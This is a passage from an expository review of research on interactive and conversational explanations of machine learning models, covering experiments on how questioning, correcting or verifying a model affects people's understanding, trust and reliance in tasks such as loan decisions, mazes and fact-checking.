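A more flexible solution is to let people type whatever they want to know. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that works in four steps:

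1. The user types a question, such as what would happen to the predictions for patients over 30 if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10.
2. A language model translates the question into a command made up of fixed operations. Here the operations are to select patients over 30, add 10 to their BMI and predict.
3. The system runs the command on the model that the user is asking about.
4. It inserts the results into a prewritten sentence.

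In this example, the share of patients the model predicts have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The user can then ask how important BMI is "for these people", because one of the operations looks up the group from the previous question. When a question calls for a feature attribution, the system tries several versions of LIME and SHAP. It picks the version whose top-ranked features change the prediction most when the system alters them slightly.

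This differs from asking a language model to explain its own decision. The language model in TalkToModel only translates the question, and the numbers in the answer come from running the diabetes model. The translation can be wrong. On three sets of test questions, the best translator's command matched the researchers' between 64% and 77% of the time. A wrong command can produce an accurate answer to a question the user didn't ask. The prewritten sentences repeat the conditions, such as "age greater than 30", so a careful reader might notice. Language models have improved a great deal since 2022, so a newer one would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

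Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel on 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each person answered five questions with TalkToModel and five similar ones with a popular point-and-click dashboard.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
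| Trained group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Trained group: answers correct | 62.5% | 100% |

Healthcare workers got about 79% of the questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, if unanswered questions are counted as failures. They and the trained participants were also faster with TalkToModel. The median time per question across the experiment was 76 seconds, compared with 159 with the dashboard.

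However, all the questions were about the model, for example whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular prediction. Nobody had to diagnose a patient or decide whether to believe the model. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions that required them to find the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features. The experiment therefore shows that conversation makes facts about a model much easier to find. One of the trained participants was wary of getting answers so easily, and preferred to look at the data and reach a conclusion without help.

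### Correcting the model

With these systems, a user who finds a fault still can't fix it. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a way for users to correct the model's reasons as well as read them. In its example, an engineer wants her email program to put a colleague's messages about hockey in a sports folder. If she moves one message there, the program can't determine whether she moved it because of the topic or the sender. If she can see which words the program uses, she can tell it directly that "hockey" matters.

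Their prototype sorted messages about hockey and baseball. For each message, it showed how many messages were already in each folder and which words had influenced the prediction. The more a word favoured one sport, the larger it appeared. A separate chart listed every word the model used. Users could add words, remove them, or drag a bar up or down to change a word's importance. The model then recalculated all its predictions, and the screen marked those that had changed. Users could reverse mistakes with an undo button.

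Dragging a bar changes the model through a simple formula. The model estimates how likely a word *n* is to occur in a folder *c* as

$$\Pr(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

where *F* is the number of times the word has occurred in that folder's messages, *p* is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1, and the sums run over all the words the model uses. Suppose the model uses ten words, which have occurred 90 times in the hockey folder, and "ice" accounts for three of those. Its probability is (1 + 3) / (10 + 90), or 4%. If the user drags the bar until *p* for "ice" is 21, the probability becomes (21 + 3) / (30 + 90), or 20%. If the probability for baseball is 1%, each "ice" in a message used to multiply the odds in favour of hockey by 4, and now multiplies them by 20.

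In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience spent 30 minutes improving a model that started with ten labelled messages. One group used the full prototype, while the other saw no explanations and could only label more messages. People with the full prototype labelled 47 messages on average, compared with 182 in the other group, but ended with better models. Their average F1 score was 0.85, compared with 0.77. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's choices that are right with the share of relevant messages it finds.

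That advantage depended on the model using a short list of words. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the models on every word in the labelled messages, the group that had only labelled messages scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. Explaining a correction was more efficient than supplying another example, but a large number of examples worked better.

People who had seen the explanations also scored 52% higher on a test of how the model worked, averaging 15.8 out of 24 against 10.4. Most of the difference came from questions about words that had no obvious connection with a topic but still affected the predictions. The comparison favors the explanations, because that group could also consult a chart of important words during the test. Most people in both groups got every question about the effect of folder size wrong, even though the prototype displayed it for every message.

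Letting users correct the model suits email sorting because the user decides which folder is right, but a loan officer's opinion doesn't determine whether an applicant will repay. If every officer could adjust the bank's model, some would correct its faults and others would add their own prejudices, and applicants would get different decisions depending on who handled their file. A bank could instead collect officers' corrections and test them on past loans before changing the model.

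### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Users who question a model's recommendation still start from that recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that the model not give one. Miller imagines two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against that and any alternatives you raise. Most explainable AI works like Bluster, and Miller wants "evaluative AI" that works like Prudence. When Miller described the two friends to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster, though people may prefer Prudence without making better decisions with that kind of help.

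The main example is diagnosing a skin lesion. The system highlights the three reasonably likely diagnoses out of seven possible ones, without ranking them. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The screen lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then examine another diagnosis in the same way before deciding.

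Miller argues that letting users question the model fits the way experts think. Experts often begin with a hunch and then test it, so software should help them test it. Miller cites research on trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who stuck to one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better.

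One way to calculate such evidence is a measure called weight of evidence, which Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used in a system that people tested with better results than ordinary recommendations. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, a standard form of the measure is

$$\text{weight} = \ln \frac{\Pr(e \mid h)}{\Pr(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose the officer is considering whether an applicant will default. If 30% of defaulters and 10% of other borrowers have missed two payments, the missed payments have a weight of ln 3, or 1.1. If 40% of defaulters and 60% of others have been in their job for at least four years, the applicant's four years have a weight of −0.4. If the two facts are independent within each group, the weights add up to 0.7, which doubles the odds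 of default.

The officer sees the evidence on both sides, whereas a rationale for refusal might include only the missed payments. But the officer also needs to know how common default is. If one borrower in ten defaults, doubling the odds raises the risk to 18%, so this applicant will still probably repay. An officer who saw only that the evidence favoured default could easily conclude that default was likely.

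Showing both sides can also lower people's overall accuracy, as it did in Bansal and colleagues' pilot experiment. Withholding the recommendation deprives people of useful information when the model is much better than they are.

Miller accepts that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. The proposal is therefore meant for important, fairly rare decisions, where the person has time and is accountable for the result. It could suit a doctor with an unusual lesion, or a loan officer with one large business loan, better than an officer with 60 small applications to finish by evening.

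### Verification in place of explanation

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with more than 40 authors, argues that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust with post-hoc explanations of complex models and should instead develop ways to verify the models' outputs. It cites Hoffman's review of 34 explainable systems, which found that systems that adapt through interaction help people most in making sense of an AI but are the least common.

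Their most ambitious argument is that post-hoc explanation contradicts itself. If a second model explains the first one completely and faithfully, the first was never opaque and needed no explanation. If it doesn't, people need a third model to explain how the second relates to the first, then a fourth, and so on without end.

Both halves of this argument fail. If researchers find a simple model that fully explains a complicated one, they have learned something, even if nobody needs the complicated one afterwards. And people can use an incomplete explanation without explaining it in turn, as long as they know how far to rely on it. They can measure how often it predicts the original model's output, as Ribeiro and colleagues proposed for LIME. Rudin's more modest objection still stands, because the officer can't tell from that figure whether the explanation is right about this applicant.

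Afroogh and colleagues also reject the idea that making explanations interactive can fix them. If an explanation misrepresents the model, they argue, an expert who approves it only creates "expert-endorsed misinformation". This is a strong objection to a chatbot that discusses SHAP scores, since asking more questions about a misleading chart doesn't correct it. The objection doesn't apply when users edit an input and rerun the model, as the officer who found the jump at 35,000 did, because they are observing the model's own behaviour and not a second model's approximation of it.

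The paper's alternative is also less like questioning a model than the word "interactive" suggests. It favours evaluative AI, among other approaches, but specialists would do most of the checking. Panels of experts would test a model's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify it for particular uses and keep records of its performance. Ordinary users would rely on the model because they trust those experts. The paper compares this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have taken safely for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it works.

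The comparison supports testing models before anyone relies on them, but an officer handles one application at a time. If tests show that the model gets 80 applications in 100 right, the officer still has to work out whether it got this one wrong. A qualified expert should check such an output under the paper's own proposal, and in a bank that expert is usually the loan officer.

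## Whether questioning a model improves judgment

A loan officer who spends an afternoon questioning a credit model and changing its inputs will probably feel that they understand it. They may be right, or they may feel reassured only because every question got an answer. Even an officer who does understand the model may still be no better at telling its good advice from bad. Some experiments on interactive explanations have measured what people learn about a model, and others have measured how well people decide with its help.

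### What people learn by changing the inputs

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) provides good evidence that people learn something from interacting with a model. The study showed 199 people, most of whom knew little about algorithms, a model that graded applicants to a US master's programme from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Some participants could change an applicant's test scores and other details and see how the decision changed. Others could only browse a fixed set of applicants. Half of each group also saw a bar chart of how the applicant's details added up to the decision. A comparison group saw only a list of the 15 attributes the model used.

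Participants then took a 12-question quiz about the model. In some questions, they had to predict its decision on an applicant or say which of two improvements would help an applicant more. Anyone can guess that better grades help, so the researchers also hid the names of three attributes and asked what effect raising each one would have.

| What participants had | Correct answers out of 12 |
|---|---|
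| List of attributes only | 4.6 |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 |
| Fixed applicants and bar chart | 6.0 |
| Adjustable applicants | 6.9 |
| Adjustable applicants and bar chart | 7.5 |

Being able to change the inputs raised people's scores by 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers, and they also rated their own understanding higher. The bar chart improved scores too, but did not make people feel that they understood more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart showed people how complicated the model was.

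People who used the adjustable versions spent over four minutes longer on the task, which may account for some of what they learned. Trust in the model was about the same in all five groups. Some participants objected to any algorithm making such decisions, however well they understood it. One was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision".

Slack and colleagues also found that people answered questions about a model more accurately when they could ask it things in ordinary language. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that people learn how a model behaves by questioning it, but neither required participants to decide whether the model was right.

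### Ten loan decisions

He and colleagues measured understanding, trust and decisions in one experiment. Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applications, which the researchers chose so that the model was right about seven. In a pilot, 20 people working without the model got about 60% right, so the model's advice was somewhat better than most participants' own judgment. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

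After their first decision on each application, one group saw only the model's prediction. A second also had a dashboard with a tab for each of five explanation methods, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs. A third got the same explanations from a chat assistant by choosing questions from a menu. A fourth used an "evaluative" version of this assistant, which steered the conversation towards the participant's own reasons. A fifth could type any question to an assistant run by the language model GPT-4, which chose a suitable explanation method and put the result into words.

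| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Menu chat | Evaluative chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the model | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| RAIR (accepting right advice) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR (resisting wrong advice) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

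All four kinds of explanation made people agree with the model more, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. Every group would have done better by accepting all ten predictions, which would have given an accuracy of 0.70. People with explanations were much worse at resisting wrong advice. Those who chatted with GPT-4 were significantly worse at it than those with the dashboard, and they spent nearly three times as long on the experiment as people who saw only the prediction.

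Persuasion alone would produce much the same results. When people with explanations disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer about 57% of the time, compared with 31% for people without explanations. The model was about 10 percentage points more accurate than people on their own. If explanations made people switch in an extra 26% of disagreements, whether the model was right or wrong, accuracy would rise by 0.26 × 10, or about 3 points. The average rise across the four groups was also about 3 points. The pilot was small, so the match may be partly luck, but there is no sign in the accuracy figures that questioning helped people tell right advice from wrong.

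In every group, RAIR and RSR add up to less than 1, which would normally mean that people switched to wrong advice more readily than to right advice. The choice of applications may be one reason. The model was highly confident in two of its three mistakes, so its reasons for them probably looked strong. But each person's RSR depends on at most three cases, and on fewer if their own first answer to any of them was wrong. The large gap between the groups with and without explanations is therefore more informative than the exact scores.

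### Felt and measured understanding

In He and colleagues' study, people with the dashboard or either menu-based chat gave similar ratings of their own understanding. All three groups found the model more understandable and predictable than the prediction-only group did, but they did not differ significantly from one another on any measure of trust. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the chat assistant gave people a better understanding of the model and more trust in it than the dashboard did.

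The researchers also tested understanding more objectively. They asked participants which three features had most influenced their own decisions, and compared the answers with SHAP's ranking of the features that mattered to the model. The GPT-4 group scored significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations, although its members had looked at SHAP results more often than people who used the menu-based chats. Perhaps they remembered less from a paragraph about the ranking than others did from the chart. The measure is flawed because someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would also score badly.

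People who felt they understood the model better tended to accept more of its wrong advice. Those who scored higher on the objective measure of understanding also accepted more wrong advice, but they accepted more right advice too and made more accurate decisions overall. These are only correlations, but they suggest that real understanding helped people make better decisions, and that people's feeling of understanding was a poor guide to how well they understood the model.

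The GPT-4 results call for some caution. He and colleagues recruited that group later, so its members may have differed from the other participants, and the plan they registered in advance did not include it. GPT-4 is also an old model. A newer one would probably describe the charts more accurately, but it would also write more convincingly, which could make people rely on it even more.

The evaluative chat drew on Miller's idea that software should help people test their own hunches. If a participant had named income as a reason, for example, the assistant might offer to show how income affected the model's predictions. The evaluative chat was not significantly better than the ordinary menu chat. But this was a weak test of Miller's proposal, because participants still saw the model's recommendation, which Miller would withhold.

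### Cases unlike the training data

Questioning a model might be more useful on cases unlike its training data, because the model makes more mistakes there and a person may be able to spot them. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with 1,296 people on each of three tasks. The tasks were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and to guess a person's profession from a short biography.

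The researchers trained their models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and on longer biographies. They then tested participants on ten cases that resembled the training data and ten that did not, such as younger defendants. The models were about 10 percentage points less accurate on unfamiliar defendants and 7 points less accurate on unfamiliar biographies.

Some participants could edit a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. They made no better decisions on familiar or unfamiliar cases than people who saw fixed highlights, and were no less likely to accept wrong predictions. With 216 people in each version of each task, the experiment was large enough to detect quite small effects. But in both tasks about defendants, people who could edit the details were more likely to say the AI's help was useful.

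Interviews with 15 people in a pilot suggest why the tool had so little effect. Some used the controls only when prompted, while others played with them at great length. One person said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do". Another used the controls on the first few examples to see how the AI made its decisions, then felt no need for them.

Interaction may also have drawn people's attention to the wrong things. In the task about release before trial, people with interactive explanations were more likely to say that age and type of offence had influenced them, and less likely to mention prior convictions, one of the three features most closely related to the outcome. In the task about reoffending, they mentioned race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that interaction reinforced existing prejudices, since people who choose their own questions may ask about what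 they already suspect. But race was among the features most closely related to reoffending in those data, so some participants may have noticed a real pattern.

### Why people like having some control

People may value these tools partly because they enjoy having a say. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to forecast how 20 school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants knew that a statistical model was available and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to use all of its forecasts or none. Others could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule the model on half of the students.

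People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could modify its forecasts. This made their own forecasts more accurate, because the model forecast better than most people. In a second experiment, it made little difference how much they could change the forecasts. In a third, people who could make changes were more satisfied and more likely to believe the model forecast better than they did.

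A little control made these people more willing to rely on the model, although they received no explanation of how it weighed the information about a student. A loan officer who edits an application and watches the score change has less control than they did, because the model's prediction for the real application stays the same, but the officer may feel a similar sense of control. That feeling could be one reason Sunny's 15 participants gave the highest trust ratings to explanations they could query.

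### Making people think before they accept advice

Designers can make it harder for users to accept an answer without thinking, instead of waiting for them to ask questions. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. A hospital, for example, might use a checklist or require a doctor to rule out an alternative diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* reports an experiment with three such measures for AI advice. One hid the advice until the user clicked a button, another made the user decide first, and the third imposed a 30-second wait.

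The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient, even though a person could often see it in the photograph.

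| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice followed | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing measures clearly reduced overreliance, but people without any AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed and the AI was right about three quarters of the meals, which implies that people's success on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing people to think seems to have made them somewhat more sceptical of all the AI's advice, as well as better at catching its mistakes.

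People found the versions with forcing measures significantly more complex. Average trust was 3.72 out of 5 with the measures and 3.91 without them, and people's wish to use the system again fell by a similar amount, but neither difference was significant. These results are less clear-cut than the researchers' conclusion that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Across the whole experiment, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. A bank that chose its software by asking loan officers what they liked could therefore pick a version that leads to more mistakes.

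The researchers also checked who benefited, using a short questionnaire on "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort, to split participants into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half. When the AI was wrong, the forcing measures raised the higher half's success on the whole task from 2% to 11%. The lower half's rise, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. The two halves gained about equally on the easier first step of choosing which ingredient to remove, so the higher half's extra benefit came mainly from the harder part of the task. The higher half also trusted the forcing versions less than the simple ones, while the lower half trusted both equally.

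One of these measures is to have people decide before they see the model's prediction. All participants in He and colleagues' loan experiment did this, yet those with explanations still gave up most of their correct answers when the model disagreed. Deciding first may offer little protection if the person then spends several minutes reading reasons to change their answer.

The AI can also question the user. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) divided 108 people among six kinds of help with choosing meals for someone with diabetes. In one, the AI asked questions that prompted people to reflect on its suggestion. These questions did not significantly improve people's accuracy, although showing them how confident the AI was did. With only 18 people receiving each kind of help, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the questions.

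People can have a long exchange with a chatbot without thinking carefully. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people did three tasks with a chatbot whose answers included plausible false information that the researchers had planted. The people least influenced by it tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had checked the chatbot's response. Those most influenced kept going back to what the chatbot had written. People who found the tasks difficult may have gone back because they had little else to rely on, so the pattern does not show that returning to the chatbot caused their mistakes.

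### An experiment that could settle the question

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that conversation makes explanations easier to use but can also create misplaced trust and an illusion of understanding. To find out which effect matters more, researchers would have to test the same people on their knowledge of the model, their confidence in that knowledge and the quality of their decisions. The paper also suggests a suitable task, in which users must identify the model's errors and compensate for them.

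The experiment would need to separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of reading the answers. Researchers could pair each participant who questions a credit model with another who sees the same answers in the same order but cannot choose the questions. If choosing the questions helps, the first participant should make better decisions than the second. A third group would see only the predictions and spend as long on each application as the other two groups, to test whether any benefit comes from taking more time.

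The experiment should include some model mistakes that questioning could expose and some that it could not. An officer who questions the model might discover that the score jumps suddenly at an income of 35,000, or that the model treats a credit record as missing. No question to the model would reveal that a borrower will lose their job next year. If the experiment included only mistakes that questioning could not expose, questioning would look useless however well people did it.

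It would also need much more wrong advice than He and colleagues used. If their participants were initially right 60% of the time on the three applications the model got wrong, each group of 61 people provided only about 110 opportunities to resist wrong advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in resistance from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 390 opportunities in each group, and more in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. Showing 12 wrong predictions to each of a few hundred people per group would provide more than enough.

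If questioning improves judgment, people who question the model should accept more of its right advice or reject more of its wrong advice, without getting worse at the other. If questioning only makes people more confident, they should agree with the model more and feel they understand it better, but do no better on a quiz about how it works. They might also do well on the quiz but make just as many mistakes about applicants. Based on existing experiments, this last result is the most likely for people new to both the model and the task.

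## Whether the user can check the explanation

People can learn a lot about how a model behaves by questioning it and still not know whether its answer in a particular case is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't let the user do this.

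In one of their examples, an AI says that a large maze has a way through. Anyone who doubts this has to search for a path themselves, which takes as long as it would have without the AI. But if the AI draws its path, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They don't need to know how the AI found the path. This check can confirm the AI's claim but can't refute it, since the maze may have another way through even if the drawn path crosses a wall.

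The same kind of explanation can let a user check an AI's answer on one task but not on another. Suppose an AI highlights the text that most influenced its answer. A user who asks where Albert Einstein was born can check the answer by reading a highlighted sentence that gives his birthplace as Ulm, provided the text comes from a source they trust. But if the question is whether a film review is favourable, highlighted praise for the special effects is not enough to check the answer, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

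People who can check an AI's answers can benefit even from an AI that is much worse than they are. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. A user accepts the right answers and works out the rest alone. If *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the user's accuracy without help, then

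$$\text{accuracy together} = a + (1-a)\,h$$

Someone who would get 80% right alone gets 82% with this AI, and someone who would get 50% gets 55%. If the explanations had only made the AI more persuasive, both people would have done worse.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanations let people check the AI's answers in five of them. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence levels.

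The pattern may look neater than it is, because Fok and Weld already knew the experiments' results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Another reader might have sorted some of the explanations differently. A better test would keep the task the same and vary how easy the explanation is to check.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit, often unconsciously. If checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer. The researchers think this is why explanations didn't reduce overreliance in earlier experiments.

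For example, suppose a bank uses an AI to read each applicant's income from a bundle of scanned payslips. The AI gets 20% of the incomes wrong, and each error costs the bank £10 to fix later. A loan officer who reads the whole bundle will find any error, but this takes £3 worth of time. Checking therefore saves an average of £2 per application (0.2 × £10) but costs £3, so skipping it is rational.

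Now suppose the AI marks the line on the payslip where it found the figure. Checking that line is worthwhile if it takes only £1 worth of time and still reveals every error.

In general, checking pays when

$$p\,s\,L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *s* is the share of errors that the check reveals, *L* is the cost of an error and *c* is the cost of checking.

| What the officer does | Average saving | Cost of checking |
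|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole bundle | £2.00 | £3 |
| Looks at the marked line | £2.00 | £1 |
| Looks at the marked line, which reveals half the errors | £1.00 | £1 |
| Looks at the marked line when the AI is wrong only 5% of the time | £0.50 | £1 |

The third row could describe an AI that often copies the right line from an out-of-date payslip, which the officer wouldn't notice without looking at the other payslips. The last row shows a drawback of more accurate models. Checking them is no longer worthwhile, so their remaining mistakes get through.

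The person who checks an explanation is often not the one harmed by a mistake. The error costs the bank £10, but the officer has a queue of applications and may skip checks that the bank would want. Participants in online experiments often earn the same fee whether or not they are right, which may be one reason so many of them barely look at explanations.

This reasoning also offers another way to understand measures that force people to think before they accept advice. A 30-second wait adds to the time it takes to accept an answer, whereas an explanation that is easy to verify reduces the effort of checking it.

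### Five experiments with mazes

In Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right for 80% of the mazes. When it showed its path to a wrong exit, the path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the path highlighted on the maze. On small and medium mazes, the two groups accepted wrong exits about equally often. On large mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. The researchers had expected an improvement on medium mazes too, and afterwards suggested that these weren't hard enough. That may be true, but unless researchers can say in advance how hard a maze must be, almost any result could fit the theory.

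The second experiment is more convincing. Some people received the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", instead of a highlighted line. The list contained the same information but was much harder to check against the maze. On both medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong exits with the list than with the line, and about as many as people who had no explanation. This also counts against the idea that any explanation makes an AI more persuasive, because people did not become more trusting when given a list that few would bother to follow.

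The researchers then tried to make the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible by turning the path blue where it went through a wall. Nobody who saw these paths accepted a wrong exit. However, this group had only 15 people, who saw three wrong exits each. A program that can detect when a path crosses a wall could also withhold the answer, so few real systems would show such an explanation.

In the fourth experiment, people also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, people could choose between more pay and an explanation. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much of the 100 credits for a maze people would give up for the explanation. People valued a highlighted path about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 credits more than a list of directions.

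Together, these experiments are good evidence that the effort of checking affects how often people accept wrong advice. But in a maze, anyone can see that a path is wrong because it runs into a wall. A SHAP chart has no such visible sign of error, and each bar may be accurate even when the advice is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their results apply to tasks without a certain answer, or to explanations that only approximate how a model reached its output.

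### Visual puzzles and law-exam questions

The same kind of explanation can be useful on one task and useless on another, as Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Persuasion Paradox*. They ran two experiments with visual puzzles and one with questions from the US law school admission test. All participants were university students paid for each correct answer.

Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of pictures with one missing, and students had to choose the picture that completed the pattern. In the first experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written rationale or a heatmap. They could change their answer at each step.

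| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate, while the explanation only made them more confident. On puzzles where the student and the AI had disagreed at first and the AI was wrong, 33.7% of students' answers were right before the explanation, and the same share were right after it.

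The second experiment compared different kinds of help by dividing 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked without AI, and the others saw an AI's answers to ten puzzles. The AI got six right. On the puzzles it got wrong, students who read rationales answered correctly 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability that the AI assigned to each possible answer.

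That difference comes from small numbers of answers, 13 right out of 80 in one group and 30 out of 80 in the other. Across the four groups that had AI help, differences in how often students recovered from its mistakes were not statistically significant (*p* = .055). The rationales and the probabilities also came from two different AI models. The researchers chose puzzles separately for each group so that the AI would always get six out of ten right, so some groups may have had easier puzzles than others.

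Rationales did much better on the law-exam questions. The researchers divided 80 students into four groups of 20, and the AI was again right on six out of ten questions.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Accepted the AI's right answers | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
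| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI's rationale | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read the AI's rationales were considerably more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. No group worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether they were also more accurate than students working alone.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written rationales suit verbal arguments better than visual puzzles, where readers have to translate the words into shapes and positions before they can use them. This fits the theory about the effort of checking, because a student can compare a sentence about an argument with the argument itself but has to test a sentence about a pattern against eight pictures.

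The result seems to conflict with Fok and Weld's view that written rationales for law-exam questions don't allow verification. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, such rationales helped people no more than the AI's confidence level did. The results may differ because Cohen and colleagues asked their AI to comment on every answer choice, so students could compare its comments on the answer it chose with those on the others.

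Fok and Weld had predicted something similar about a harder maze, in which the user has to find the exit with the shortest path. They expected that showing the shortest path to every exit would help, but that showing only a path to the recommended exit would not, because the user couldn't tell whether another exit was closer. Still, Cohen and colleagues used a different model and different questions from Bansal and colleagues, so the comments on every choice may not explain why their results differed.

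The paper has changed its conclusions. An earlier version presented the puzzle results as a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident without making them more accurate. It claimed that rationales substantially reduced students' ability to recover from the AI's mistakes, and that probabilities worked significantly better. The current version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reports only that students shown probabilities scored highest on the puzzles, and concludes that no kind of help is best for every task. The more cautious version is easier to defend, because the experiments used groups of 20 and no one calculated beforehand how many people they needed.

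### When people look at the evidence

When an AI checks facts, users can verify its answer by reading the sources it used. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people saw an AI's verdict on each of eight claims and decided whether to use it or ask for more research. They could click to open the two documents the AI had used for each verdict. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of how certain the AI was, and a third had no explanation.

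Only three people never opened a document. Among those without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. People with explanations therefore checked less, but this doesn't seem to have harmed their decisions. Across all groups, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, with no significant difference between the groups.

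People said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions. Those with written explanations used them in about 60%. People relied on explanations somewhat more when the AI was right, and several described them as handy summaries when they matched the documents. Mismatches were also useful, and one participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

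In earlier experiments that only linked to outside sources, 10% to 28% of people followed the links. The much higher rate here may be because the documents were on the same screen, which made them easier to check, although the tasks also differed. Since everyone could open the documents, the experiment doesn't show how much access to them improved decisions. Participants could also ask for more research without any penalty, whereas a journalist on a deadline would lose time.

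Explanations that point to evidence may help even when people can't open the sources. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied a team trivia tournament with 23 experienced players. On some questions, a team answered first, then saw answers and explanations from two AIs. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question, which the players could quickly check.

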